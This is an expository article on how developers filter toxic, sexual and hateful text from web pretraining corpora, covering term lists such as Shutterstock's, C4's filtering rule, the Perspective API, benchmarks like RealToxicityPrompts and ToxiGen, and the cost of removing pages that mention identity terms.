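# Filtering toxic and offensive text from web corpora: term lists, masking of identity terms, and the effects on what models learn

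## Why offensive text is removed before training, and what counts as offensive

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment at each point in a very large collection of documents, called a corpus. After comparing the prediction with the actual text, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment a little more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the next fragment and the terms after the bar are the text before it. Models learn grammar and a great deal of factual knowledge this way. They also learn abuse, because training rewards correct predictions equally in insults and in recipes.

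Pretraining takes so much text that developers get most of it from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. One snapshot from late 2020 held 2.6 billion pages (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021, *What's in the Box?*). Nobody picks these pages by hand, so they include pornographic sites and hate forums. Luccioni and Viviano add that people are readier to write abuse online than elsewhere because they are anonymous and face no immediate social reaction. Choosing pages by popularity does not keep offensive text out. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, and it excluded some offensive communities. Even so, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) traced at least 63,000 documents in the corpus to communities that Reddit had banned or restricted.

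Developers remove offensive text before training because they expect a model to reproduce what its corpus contains. They usually do this after removing low-quality and duplicate text, according to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). Models produced hate speech in BabyLM, a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words from a corpus meant to resemble what a child might encounter. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that the corpus had contained racist and sexualised text, and the organisers released a cleaned version. Luccioni and Viviano point out that even a model trained on a clean corpus could assemble an offensive sentence from inoffensive parts.

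### Profanity, sexual content, insults, hate speech and mentions of groups

Filters often treat five different things as one. The first is profanity, which means swearing and cursing. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (2021), which describes a contest for hate-speech detectors, uses that label only for posts that swear without abusing anybody, such as a curse over forgotten keys. The second is sexual content, which Google Cloud's *Moderate text* defines as "references to sexual acts or other lewd content". The third is insults, which degrade a person or a group, as in "You make me sick." The fourth is hate speech, which is narrower than insult. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse of a group protected for a trait such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, or abuse of people for belonging to such a group. The fifth is the mere mention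 of a social group, as in "I live with two Muslims", which contains an identity term but no abuse.

A single sentence can fall under several of these headings, which is partly why researchers have merged them. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019), another detection contest, counted a post as offensive if it contained an insult, a threat or any swearing, so a friendly swear word and a threat of violence got the same label. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had already shown the problem with this in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They collected tweets containing words from a hate-speech lexicon and had crowd workers sort them into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, put the hateful share of that collection at 5%, so the crowd workers judged that most tweets containing the listed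 words were not hate speech. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) adds that removing everything offensive may be undesirable, since swearing is so common in ordinary informal talk.

### Four cases that separate the categories

A sex-education page names body parts and sexual acts, so it is sexual content, but it insults nobody and shares little with pornography except vocabulary. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "toxic" pages, which promote or enact a harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it, and counts clinical sexual-health resources as topical. Word matching cannot distinguish the two kinds of page when they contain the same words.

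When a news report quotes a slur, the reporter is only mentioning a word that someone else used. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on a similar case, replies that repeat a hateful claim in order to rebut it. Google's Perspective API wrongly flagged 20% of these rebuttals, and GPT-4 about 9%. Röttger and colleagues used a harder test, short sentences that quote hate word for word and condemn it, and Perspective judged only 16% of them correctly. Mendu and colleagues trained their own page classifier to tell discussion from promotion, but most of its false alarms were still pages that reported on a hateful or violent incident.

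Some slurs have been reclaimed by members of the group they targeted, who use them among themselves without hostility. Whether a sentence containing such a slur is abusive depends on who is speaking to whom, which scraped text seldom records. Perspective flagged 72% of the reclaimed slurs in *HateCheck* and 66% of the slurs used as hate. The two sets contain different sentences, so the exact gap means little, but the tool did not distinguish the two uses.

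A sentence can also be hateful without containing a rude word, in which case the offense is called implicit. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of a remark that some people were "bred to be good at sports and entertainment" and little else. It contains no profanity, slur or identity term, so a filter based on a term list (a fixed list of words whose presence marks a text for removal) would miss it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that about a third of the offensive or toxic sentences in two test sets are implicit, as are 87% of the hateful sentences in another. Researchers chose what went into those sets, so the figures are not estimates for the web as a whole.

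### Errors, and how much a filter removes at once

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless text that it removes, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful text that it keeps. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for five commercial services. On ToxiGen, whose hateful statements contain no rude words, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Much of this was due to the threshold for flagging text. Perspective scored a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also flagged more harmless text.

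When harmful pages are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose 4% of a million pages are harmful, and a filter has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. It removes 32,000 harmful pages and 48,000 harmless ones, so three fifths of the pages it removes are harmless. Both error rates also depend on what the developer counts as harmful. Removing a friendly forum post full of swearing is correct if the developer wants to exclude profanity, but a false positive if the aim is to exclude only hate speech.

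Filters also differ in the unit of text they act on. The coarsest exclude whole websites using a list of banned addresses. Page filters drop a whole document because of a word it contains or a score it receives. For example, the developers of the multilingual model Apertus scored every document with a classifier and dropped the highest-scoring 5% in each language (*Apertus*, 2025). This removes the same share from a language with little toxic text as from one with a lot. Sentence filters cut only the offending sentence, and word-level methods delete or hide single words. Coarse filters can discard a long, useful article because of one slur in a reader's comment, while word-level methods leave in the hostile text around the deleted word. Most pretraining datasets go through some filtering by web address or bad words, according to *Safety Pretraining* (2025), but they still contain toxic text.

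### The Perspective API

Much of the research on filtering relies on one tool, the Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. It is a toxicity classifier, a trained model that gives a short text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be seen as rude, hateful, sexual or threatening. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that tends to drive people out of a conversation. The service also has separate scores for profanity, insults, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 241 papers that use or study the tool, observes that later work tends to keep only the toxicity score and apply a cut-off, which merges the separate categories into one.

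Both the definition and Perspective itself suit newspaper comments better than web pages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. It also had trouble with identity terms. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the score. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw calibrates the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a set of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. The objection looks right, so a score of 0.5 cannot mean that half of all web texts with that score are toxic. Scores from different years are not comparable, since Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts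 with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service shuts down on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements.

### Two tests: RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen

RealToxicityPrompts measures a model's tendency to produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model gets the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which Perspective then scores. The usual summary figure is the chance that at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2 it was 0.88 after toxic prompts and 0.48 after harmless ones. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model would reach 0.48 with only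 2.6% of its continuations toxic.

The same paper has early evidence that the training text matters. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents that Perspective rated non-toxic, and the figure for harmless prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Further training on toxic documents raised it to 0.77. Blocking every word on the Shutterstock list, a public list of obscene terms, from the model's output lowered the original figure only to 0.43. Two things weaken this as evidence for filtering. GPT-2 had already been trained on its original corpus, in which Perspective rated 4.3% of documents toxic, so the experiment tested adding clean text late rather than removing toxic text early. The experiment also used Perspective both to select the training documents and to score the results, so the scores would not have revealed errors in the selection. *TriEval* (2026), a newer set of tests, uses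 a language model to judge the outputs instead.

ToxiGen is a collection of 274,186 statements about 13 social groups, roughly half of them hateful and half harmless. It can be used to test how well a model recognises toxic text written by others. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated the statements by prompting GPT-3, an OpenAI model, with examples of the kind they wanted, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slur. For about 14,000 of the statements, they chose each next word by giving equal weight to its probability under GPT-3 and the probability a toxicity classifier gave to the wrong label, so the results were fluent and likely to be misclassified. The labels come from the prompts rather than from readers, which could have made them unreliable, but human annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked to be hate speech. Because each group has about as many harmless statements as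 hateful ones, a classifier that relies only on the group's name will do badly.

### How much of Common Crawl is hateful or sexual

Luccioni and Viviano made an early estimate from 5.8 million pages of the late-2020 snapshot. Two trained detectors flagged 4.02% and 5.24% of pages as hate speech. A hate lexicon flagged 6.38% of pages when at least three phrases had to match, and 17.78% when one was enough. Separately, 2.36% of pages had at least one term from a list drawn from adult sites. Mendu and colleagues later used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to classify a million Common Crawl pages by intent. It labelled 4.1% toxic, including 2.2% for sexual content but only 0.2% for hate and violence. GPT-4o found only 61% of the hateful pages in a hand-labelled sample, but that miss rate is far too low to explain a gap of twenty times or more. More likely, the older detectors, which were built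 around social media posts and word lists, flagged a great many pages that discuss or merely mention the content they were meant to detect. Mendu and colleagues also sampled C4, a corpus that Google made from Common Crawl by deleting, among other things, every page with a word on the Shutterstock list. In C4, toxic sexual pages fell to 0.5%, while hate and violence made up 0.3%, slightly more than in the unfiltered archive.

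## How a term-list filter works, step by step

### From search suggestions to C4

C4's developers took their term list from Shutterstock, the stock photo company. Shutterstock's engineers had written it to keep certain words out of the suggestions that appear as customers type a search. On the page that accompanies the list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock says it asks of each word, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It admits that the answers are subjective and vary with culture and language, and it invites others to add words. The question is sensible for a search box, where wrongly hiding a suggestion does customers little harm, but when the same list is used to choose a model's training data, each mistake removes a whole page.

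Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* explains the choice of a public list using a 2022 interview with one of C4's creators, who was recalling events from three years earlier. The nine engineers on the team were building a language model called T5, and none of them was in charge of the data. They wanted to make the corpus public, so Google's lawyers restricted them to public resources. Nobody on the team felt able to decide what counted as harmful web content, and Google would not have let them publish a list of their own. Using a public list avoided both problems and made somebody else responsible for the choice of words. The creator called it "the best bad option" and the filtering "bone-headed". The team had somewhat expected the filter to remove text by and about marginalised people, though they did not intend this.

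### C4's rule

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) removed every page that contained any word on the Shutterstock list. One occurrence was enough, regardless of the page's length or the word's meaning in context. They justified this on grounds of usefulness rather than safety, listing offensive language with placeholder text and computer code as text unlikely to help with tasks such as translation and summarisation.

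The original program survives in the edit history of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*. It handles each page roughly as follows:

1. It drops the page if the text is longer than 190,000 characters.
2. It splits the page into lines and discards any line that is very short or does not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark.
3. It converts each remaining line to lower case and searches it for a listed word with a character other than a letter on both sides, such as a space, a comma or a hyphen.
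4. At the first match, it drops the whole page.

Later steps delete duplicate text and pages in other languages.

Suppose a local newspaper reports on a school board meeting. The list includes "sex", "porn" and several slurs, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4. A menu item that reads "Sex and relationships" doesn't affect the report, because the program discards lines without a full stop before it checks for listed words. But the sentence "The board voted to keep sex education in ninth grade" matches, so the program discards the entire report, including the paragraphs about the budget. The pattern requires a character before the listed word, so it misses a word at the beginning of a line. The program would have kept the report if it had mentioned the subject only once, in a paragraph that began "Sex education will stay".

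### Whole words, substrings and spelling

C4's program matches whole words. Substring matching finds listed terms even inside longer words. It catches compound insults that aren't on the list, but it also catches harmless words that contain a listed term, such as "snigger", "homology" and the name of the English town Scunthorpe. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem. *LeoProfanity*, a free program that uses the Shutterstock list, matches whole words, so it allows "classic", which contains "ass".

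Whole-word matching, by contrast, misses plurals and other inflected forms unless the list contains each one, so a filter with "swastika" on its list does not catch "swastikas". This may partly explain why the Washington Post, as Orr reports, found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4 although the word is on the list. The gap at the start of lines could account for some of the others.

Converting text to lower case stops people from evading the list with odd capitals, so LeoProfanity catches "BoOb". But it also removes the capital letter that distinguishes a name from an ordinary word. If "dick" is on the list, the filter drops any biography of the novelist Philip K. Dick.

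Disguised spellings are harder to match. IFTAS's *Reserved Words List*, a short list of words to block when people register accounts online, includes each spelling as a separate entry. It has four spellings of one racial slur because two of the letters can each be replaced by a digit (2 × 2). A word with five such letters would need 2⁵ = 32 entries, and more to cover added asterisks or spaces. Disguises probably matter less on ordinary web pages than on social media, since the author of a web page seldom has a filter to get past.

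Matching letters cannot distinguish between the meanings of a word. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a study of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, found that "bitch" was frequent in one collection of old newspapers, where it always referred to a female dog or another animal.

### Phrases, thresholds and how much to delete

A list can include phrases, which lets a developer ban combinations of words that are harmless separately. C4's program searches for the literal characters one line at a time, so it misses a phrase with an extra space or a line break in the middle. Treating a phrase as a unit can also prevent false matches. *CASPR* (2021) describes a chatbot from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational systems, that checks what users say against a list of sensitive phrases. Before checking, it picks out proper names and treats each as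 a single unit, so a listed word inside a film title should no longer trigger the filter.

Developers also have to decide how many matches it takes to remove a text. Requiring several matches instead of one spares many pages, as Luccioni and Viviano found with their hate lexicon. Developers can also count listed words as a share of the text. Arnett and colleagues report that the developers of ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, removed texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam. This kind of filter would remove a page of pornographic search terms but keep a medical article that uses two such words in 3,000.

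A filter can also delete only the sentence containing a listed word rather than the whole page, as *IT5* (2022) describes for a family of Italian models. The developers also reviewed the Italian and English lists by hand and used only some of the entries. All their cleaning steps together, including the removal of fragments and privacy notices, roughly halved the corpus. Deleting single sentences saves the rest of a good article, but it also keeps most of a page that is abusive throughout, and it can leave the next sentence referring to something that was deleted.

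### Lists in other languages

*mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) extended C4 to 101 languages in a corpus called mC4. It changed some of the cleaning rules, because many languages do not end sentences with English punctuation, but kept the rule that one listed word removes the page. Volunteers had by then translated the Shutterstock list into other languages or written new versions for them. Orr counts 28 languages with lists, including Esperanto and Klingon, so at least 73 of the 101 languages in mC4 had none. The filter had nothing to match in those languages, but it could remove a large part of a language's text if the list was badly chosen.

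Written Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a program cannot find whole words by looking for a gap on each side. *UniMax* (2023), which describes an updated version of mC4, reports that some listed terms were part of common, inoffensive words. This is the Scunthorpe problem on a much larger scale. The developers dropped every term that had removed more than 10% of the pages in its language, and the Chinese part of the corpus more than doubled. The 10% cut-off catches only the worst cases, since a term that wrongly removes 9% of the pages in a language stays on the list.

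The updated corpus also has what *UniMax* calls a soft filter, which lets through a random 0.1% of the pages with listed words. This is meant to let a model see every term at least occasionally, which would probably help it detect toxic text. It should work for common words, but rare ones may still be excluded entirely. If a term occurs on only 500 pages, the chance that any of them gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To guarantee some exposure, a developer would have to keep a minimum number of pages for each term instead.

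### Length and the chance of removal

A filter that removes a text after a single match removes long texts more often than short ones, even when they are equally harmless. Suppose one word in every 10,000 in harmless texts is on the list (the numbers in this example are invented). If the listed words are scattered at random, each word has a 0.9999 chance of not being on the list, so a text of n words has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of containing none. The filter therefore removes the text with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

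In real text, words cluster by topic. An article on breast cancer uses the word "breast" many times, and most other articles never use it. The last column of the table keeps the same overall rate but assumes listed words come in bursts of five, with one burst in every 50,000 words.

| Text | Length in words | Chance of removal, random scatter | Chance of removal, bursts of five |
|---|---|---|---|
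| Comment | 50 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Web page | 2,000 | 18% | 4% |
| Book | 50,000 | 99% | 63% |

Clustering weakens the effect but does not remove it. In C4 itself, the book would never have reached the term list, because the limit of 190,000 characters excludes anything longer than about 32,000 words, at about six characters per word including the space.

The published sizes of C4 with and without the list also suggest that longer pages are more likely to be removed. According to the counts in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the list removed about 8% of pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the remaining pages averaged about 430. Pornographic pages may simply be longer than others, which could explain some of this gap, but a difference of more than three to one is what one would expect if length itself made removal more likely.

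Both of the milder designs avoid the problem. A filter that deletes only sentences removes about 0.2% of 20-word sentences, whether they are in a comment, a page or a book. A filter that counts the share of listed words is less likely to remove long texts than short ones. With a threshold of 1%, a single match is enough to remove a 50-word comment, but a 2,000-word page needs 20 matches, and at the rate in this example it has 0.2 on average.

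### Comments and dialogue

Chatbot developers have often used online discussions, where the texts are much shorter and people swear more. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit conversations from 2005 to 2017. Each training example was a reply and the conversation before it. The researchers removed an example if its reply contained a phrase from a large term list, and they excluded many subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, likely to contain offensive text. After these and several other filters, 147 million examples remained, with 1.8 billion words in total, or about 12 words each.

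With replies this short, a false match discards little text, and few harmless replies match by accident. Even if one word in 200 were on the list, again an invented rate, the filter would remove only about 6% of 12-word replies. But a short reply gives less context than a web page, so doubtful cases are harder for a developer to check.

Zhang and colleagues applied the list only to the replies in DialoGPT's training data, which the model learns to write. If one user posted an insult and another answered calmly, the exchange could stay in the data. This seems better than removing every conversation that contains abuse, since a chatbot will meet abusive users and has to learn how to answer them. After filtering, the model still sometimes produced toxic replies, so Zhang and colleagues held back the code for generating replies.

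Facebook's researchers went about it differently. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, filtered their Reddit data with a classifier trained to recognise unsafe messages instead of a list of phrases. They tried two versions:

- One removed a training example if the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it.
- The other removed everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged.

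Removing authors who are often abusive also discards their polite posts, and it keeps occasional insults from everyone else. Xu and colleagues argue that filtering has to cover the large Reddit corpus used in pretraining. If developers clean only the smaller datasets used afterwards, the model has already learned the offensive language and can still use it.

Xu and colleagues used a term list at a later stage, when the finished chatbot was writing its replies. The program builds several candidate replies word by word and drops any candidate that is about to include a listed phrase. This leaves the training data unchanged, and the chatbot can usually rephrase a harmless sentence that would have used a listed word. But Xu and colleagues point out that the model can still write an offensive reply using only unlisted words.

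Xu and colleagues also raise an objection to filtering dialogue at all, whether with a list or a classifier. Chatbots often copy what the user has just written, and a model trained without examples of abuse may not respond to it appropriately and may repeat it. They therefore tried keeping the offensive message and replacing the human reply with a safe one, such as an offer to change the subject. This still requires a classifier to find the offensive messages, but it gives the model an example of how to respond to each one.

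### When the list contains identity terms

The faults described so far mostly come from how the filter matches words, but the choice of words matters at least as much, especially when a list includes the names of social groups. If "Muslim" and "Muslims" are on the list, the filter removes "I live with two Muslims" as well as any threat that uses either word. Suppose 1,000 comments contain these words and 100 of them are hostile. The filter removes all 1,000, including 900 harmless ones, so the model learns nothing from these comments about how people ordinarily use the words. It may still learn some hostility from comments that refer to Muslims by an insulting code word that isn't on the list.

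*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of sentences from a news corpus that contain words often found on term lists, such as "gays", "whites", "abortion" and "terrorist". One sentence asks about the political power of gays and lesbians, and another says that a good Christian can live in a society with legal abortion. A filter with these words on its list would remove both. The collection also has vicious sentences, including one that wishes rape on prisoners, and a term list does not distinguish these from the others.

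People have sometimes included such words deliberately. The Alexa Prize required chatbots to filter potentially sensitive subjects as well as offensive ones, and the list in *CASPR* covers disability, religion, medicine and politics. In a live chatbot, a match triggers a prepared reply, which may irritate a user who only mentioned a wheelchair. If a developer used the same list to filter training comments, the model would see far fewer examples of how people talk about disability. A list can do much more damage when someone reuses it for a different purpose, as happened with Shutterstock's list.

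The Shutterstock list consists mainly of sexual words, with some swear words and slurs. Hatebase is a crowdsourced database whose contributors collected terms that people use against groups and recorded the kind of group each term targets, such as a nationality, a religion or a sexual orientation. The risk to a sex-education page therefore comes mostly from the Shutterstock list, and the risk to a history of racist language mostly from Hatebase. Hatebase also includes ordinary words that double as slurs, which helps to explain why so few of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues found using its terms turned out to be hate speech.

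C4's list of mainly sexual words probably removed little hate or violence, which Mendu and colleagues found no rarer in C4 than in unfiltered Common Crawl. Using Hatebase instead would remove more pages with slurs, including pages that quote or discuss them and pages by people who have reclaimed them. IFTAS warns that even with its own short list, some people may have cultural reasons for using a listed word or may be reclaiming it. Its list also includes "gimp", which is the name of a free image editor, and "cp", the command for copying a file on many computers. Blocking these terms in account names is unlikely to cause much trouble, but filtering a web corpus for them would remove many pages about software.

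### Why developers use lists anyway

The method has lasted despite its many faults. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes dictionaries of toxic keywords as a popular way to filter pretraining text. One reason is that searching for a few hundred words takes far less computing than running a neural network on every page. This matters at the scale of Common Crawl, which produces about 20 terabytes of text a month, according to Raffel and colleagues. A list also needs no labelled examples, which can be hard to get for a small language.

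Another advantage of a list is that anyone can read it. If a page disappears, a critic can find the word responsible and argue for taking it off the list. That is how *UniMax*'s developers found the Chinese and Japanese terms that had removed so much text. A classifier can make the same sort of mistake, but the mistake is harder to trace because nobody has written down the words that cause it. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing toxicity classifier on old texts and found that it tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters. It also seemed too sensitive to words such as "army" and "fear".

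Results from a list are also easier to reproduce, because the same list and program give the same output years later, which is not true of Perspective. To make this possible, developers need to keep a copy of the exact list they used, because contributors can add words to a public list at any time. They also need to publish the matching rules, since the same words remove different pages under whole-word and substring matching.

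None of this makes a list accurate. Even a perfect copy of C4's filter would delete the school board report and miss implicit hate. The small amount of computing a list needs is also a weaker argument for using one than it used to be, because a developer can use a list to select doubtful pages and then run a classifier only on those. This would keep some harmless pages that the list alone would delete, but it would still miss hateful pages that contain no listed word. Openness is a stronger argument for lists. According to Hugging Face's description of the dataset, the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) rebuilt C4 from Google's public code and also released a version with only the term list switched off. Researchers can compare the two versions and read exactly what the list removed.

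## What developers report doing

Outsiders learn how developers filter mainly from the technical reports that companies and research groups publish alongside a model or corpus. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 such reports on English-language models. They chose models from six public leaderboards to cover several generations. SuperGLUE and SQuAD rank older models on language understanding, MMLU-Pro and Chatbot Arena rank newer ones, and the other two test safety. They found 47 reports through the leaderboards and 13 more through references in those reports. That makes 60, so the stated total of 55 probably leaves out five of those 13, which describe a dataset or a sampling method instead of a model. They searched each report for seven words, including "filter", "toxic" and "hate", and noted what the developers disclosed about harmful text.

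They sorted the methods into eight strategies, several of which select good text instead of detecting harmful text.

| Strategy | What developers do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Collect pages that people have recommended, such as links with three or more upvotes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
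| Quality filter | Drop pages that look unlike a reference set of good text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a trained model scores as harmful | Qwen, OLMo |
| Rules | Drop text that matches a term list or another fixed rule | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| Website blocklist | Drop every page from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose websites or label harmful examples | BLOOM, LaMDA |
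| Safety policy | Rely on the team's own assessment or internal policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

Only three models are listed under rules, and of those, only T5 has developers who clearly deleted pages because of the words in them. Another ten models are in a separate group whose developers mention no filtering, which is more than are listed under any strategy. The group includes Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. It also includes Alpaca and Zephyr, whose developers started from models that others had pretrained and so had no pretraining corpus to filter.

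Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe a change over time. The developers of early models such as BERT did not address harmful text. Later developers published their filters and sometimes the filtered data, which Stranisci and Hardmeier attribute to a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The most recent developers mostly keep their code and data private and describe their filters in general terms. For example, Google's report on Gemma, an open model, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and gives no further detail. The chronology is loose, since C4's filter dates from 2019, before the 2021 paper, and the survey does not count reports by year. But Wang and colleagues also found in their own survey that many leading developers either disclosed nothing about how they built their pretraining data or listed their methods without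 giving reasons or effects.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude from this trend that developers have largely lost interest in filtering pretraining data and now rely on post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that developers publish less about filtering, since a company can filter heavily and keep the details from its competitors. The survey also wrongly puts GPT-4 in the group with no filtering. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports using a term list alongside its own classifiers to find erotic text and remove it from the pretraining data.

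### Website blocklists in place of term lists

When DeepMind, then Google's sister company, collected web pages for its Gopher model, it dropped those that failed SafeSearch, the filter that hides explicit results in Google's search engine. It rejected term lists because, according to its report *Scaling Language Models* (2021), they remove a disproportionate amount of inoffensive text associated with minority groups. The report cites the audit of C4 as evidence. SafeSearch uses various signals from the web as well as a page's words, but Arnett and colleagues point out that it mainly targets pornography. It is also proprietary, so other researchers cannot inspect or reproduce its decisions.

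DeepMind did not entirely avoid the term list, however, because Gopher's training data also included C4, which Google had already filtered with the Shutterstock list. Developers often reuse each other's corpora, so a model can be trained on text filtered in a way its own developers would not have chosen. A survey that classifies models by what their developers report doing will therefore tend to underestimate how many models a term list has affected.

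The developers of the Falcon models also decided against filtering by the words on a page. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, warn that rules like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages. They filtered by web address instead, in two ways:

- They excluded 4.6 million domains on a blocklist that they had compiled from existing lists, aimed at fraudulent and adult sites, including violent and gambling ones.
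- They scored each remaining address by the words in it, using their own list and giving more weight to worse words.

This kind of filter checks a page's address, not its text. It would probably keep the school board report that C4's program deleted, because the newspaper's domain would not be on the blocklist. If the article's address included "sex-education", a sensible weighting would count that as weak evidence. The page's length does not affect the result, and the filter takes very little compute because a developer can apply it before extracting the page's text.

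Mistakes in site blocklists are larger, since one wrong entry removes a whole site. Penedo and colleagues found popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites on commonly used blocklists, so they had to correct the lists before relying on them. Words in addresses are also hard to match, because site owners often run them together. A program that searches for parts of words would find "sex" in the address of a library in Essex, an example of the Scunthorpe problem.

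A website blocklist works best against pornography, which tends to be concentrated on dedicated sites. Hate speech also appears in forums and under news articles, where blocking the site would remove far more harmless text than hateful text. FineWeb, a large public corpus from Hugging Face, and the data for Meta's Llama 3 both exclude addresses on blocklists. Arnett and colleagues say this may remove much of the pornography but does not directly deal with other kinds of toxic text.

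According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used a term list alongside its website blocklists, counting "dirty" words to find adult websites that the blocklists had missed. This is much less drastic than C4's rule. Meta's account also contradicts Stranisci and Hardmeier, who write that Meta detected toxic content for Llama 3 but did not remove it.

Penedo and colleagues call their approach "neutral filtering". They used no trained classifiers except to identify a page's language, because they worried about adding further biases to the model. A blocklist is not entirely neutral, since somebody had to decide which sites count as adult or violent, but a published one is as open to inspection as a term list.

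### Classifiers, and a developer that filtered little

The Allen Institute for AI used classifiers for Dolma, the corpus behind its OLMo models, and made the classifiers public. According to Arnett and colleagues, these were fastText classifiers for detecting hate and "not safe for work" (NSFW) text, which is mostly sexual. FastText is a small program that represents each word and short phrase as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and computes a score from the average, so every word affects the score. In a report on a school board, words such as "budget" and "ninth grade" can outweigh "sex", which no other words could do under C4's rule.

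Averaging also reverses the effect of length. A single slur strongly affects the score of a ten-word comment but barely changes that of a 2,000-word page, so the filter may miss one hateful paragraph in a long article. Developers can avoid this by scoring sentences or paragraphs separately, but a single ambiguous word then has more influence again. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same web pages and found large differences in what each one removed. They credit Dolma's developers with checking their classifier on several dialects of English, and describe this as one of the few attempts to deal with a filter's effects on minorities.

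Arnett and colleagues report that Google used a fixed version of the Perspective API to score text for PaLM 2, then used the scores to add control tokens to part of the training data. These tokens are markers that indicate how toxic a text is. This method does not require deleting toxic text. The model still learns from it, but also learns to associate it with a particular marker, which developers can later use to steer what the model writes. Using a fixed version of Perspective kept the scores from changing whenever Jigsaw retrained the tool.

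Meta explains in *Llama 2* (2023) that it did little to remove toxic text from the pretraining data so that the model would be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. The soft filter in *UniMax* deliberately let through a few pages with listed words for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues cite a training experiment that supports this reasoning, in which filtering made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it.

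Arnett and colleagues, who work with the French company PleIAs, draw nearly the opposite conclusion for models that anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check what users type and what the model writes. Users can skip those checks once the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, so Arnett and colleagues argue that safety has to start with the training data. Llama 2's weights were also public, so the disagreement is about whether a model's ability to recognise abuse is worth the risk that it will produce it, rather than about the type of release.

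PleIAs collects old books and newspapers, which are scarce compared with web pages and so harder to replace if deleted. Arnett and colleagues therefore designed a filter that sorts texts by how toxic they are. They had Llama 3.1 rate two million samples from 0 to 3 on each of five scales, one for violence and the others for discrimination by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A text gets a 0 if it mentions a stereotype objectively and a 3 if it openly promotes hatred. They then trained a smaller classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of these ratings. Mildly toxic texts stay in the corpus with a content warning, and a language model rewrites the worst ones in a "detoxified" form.

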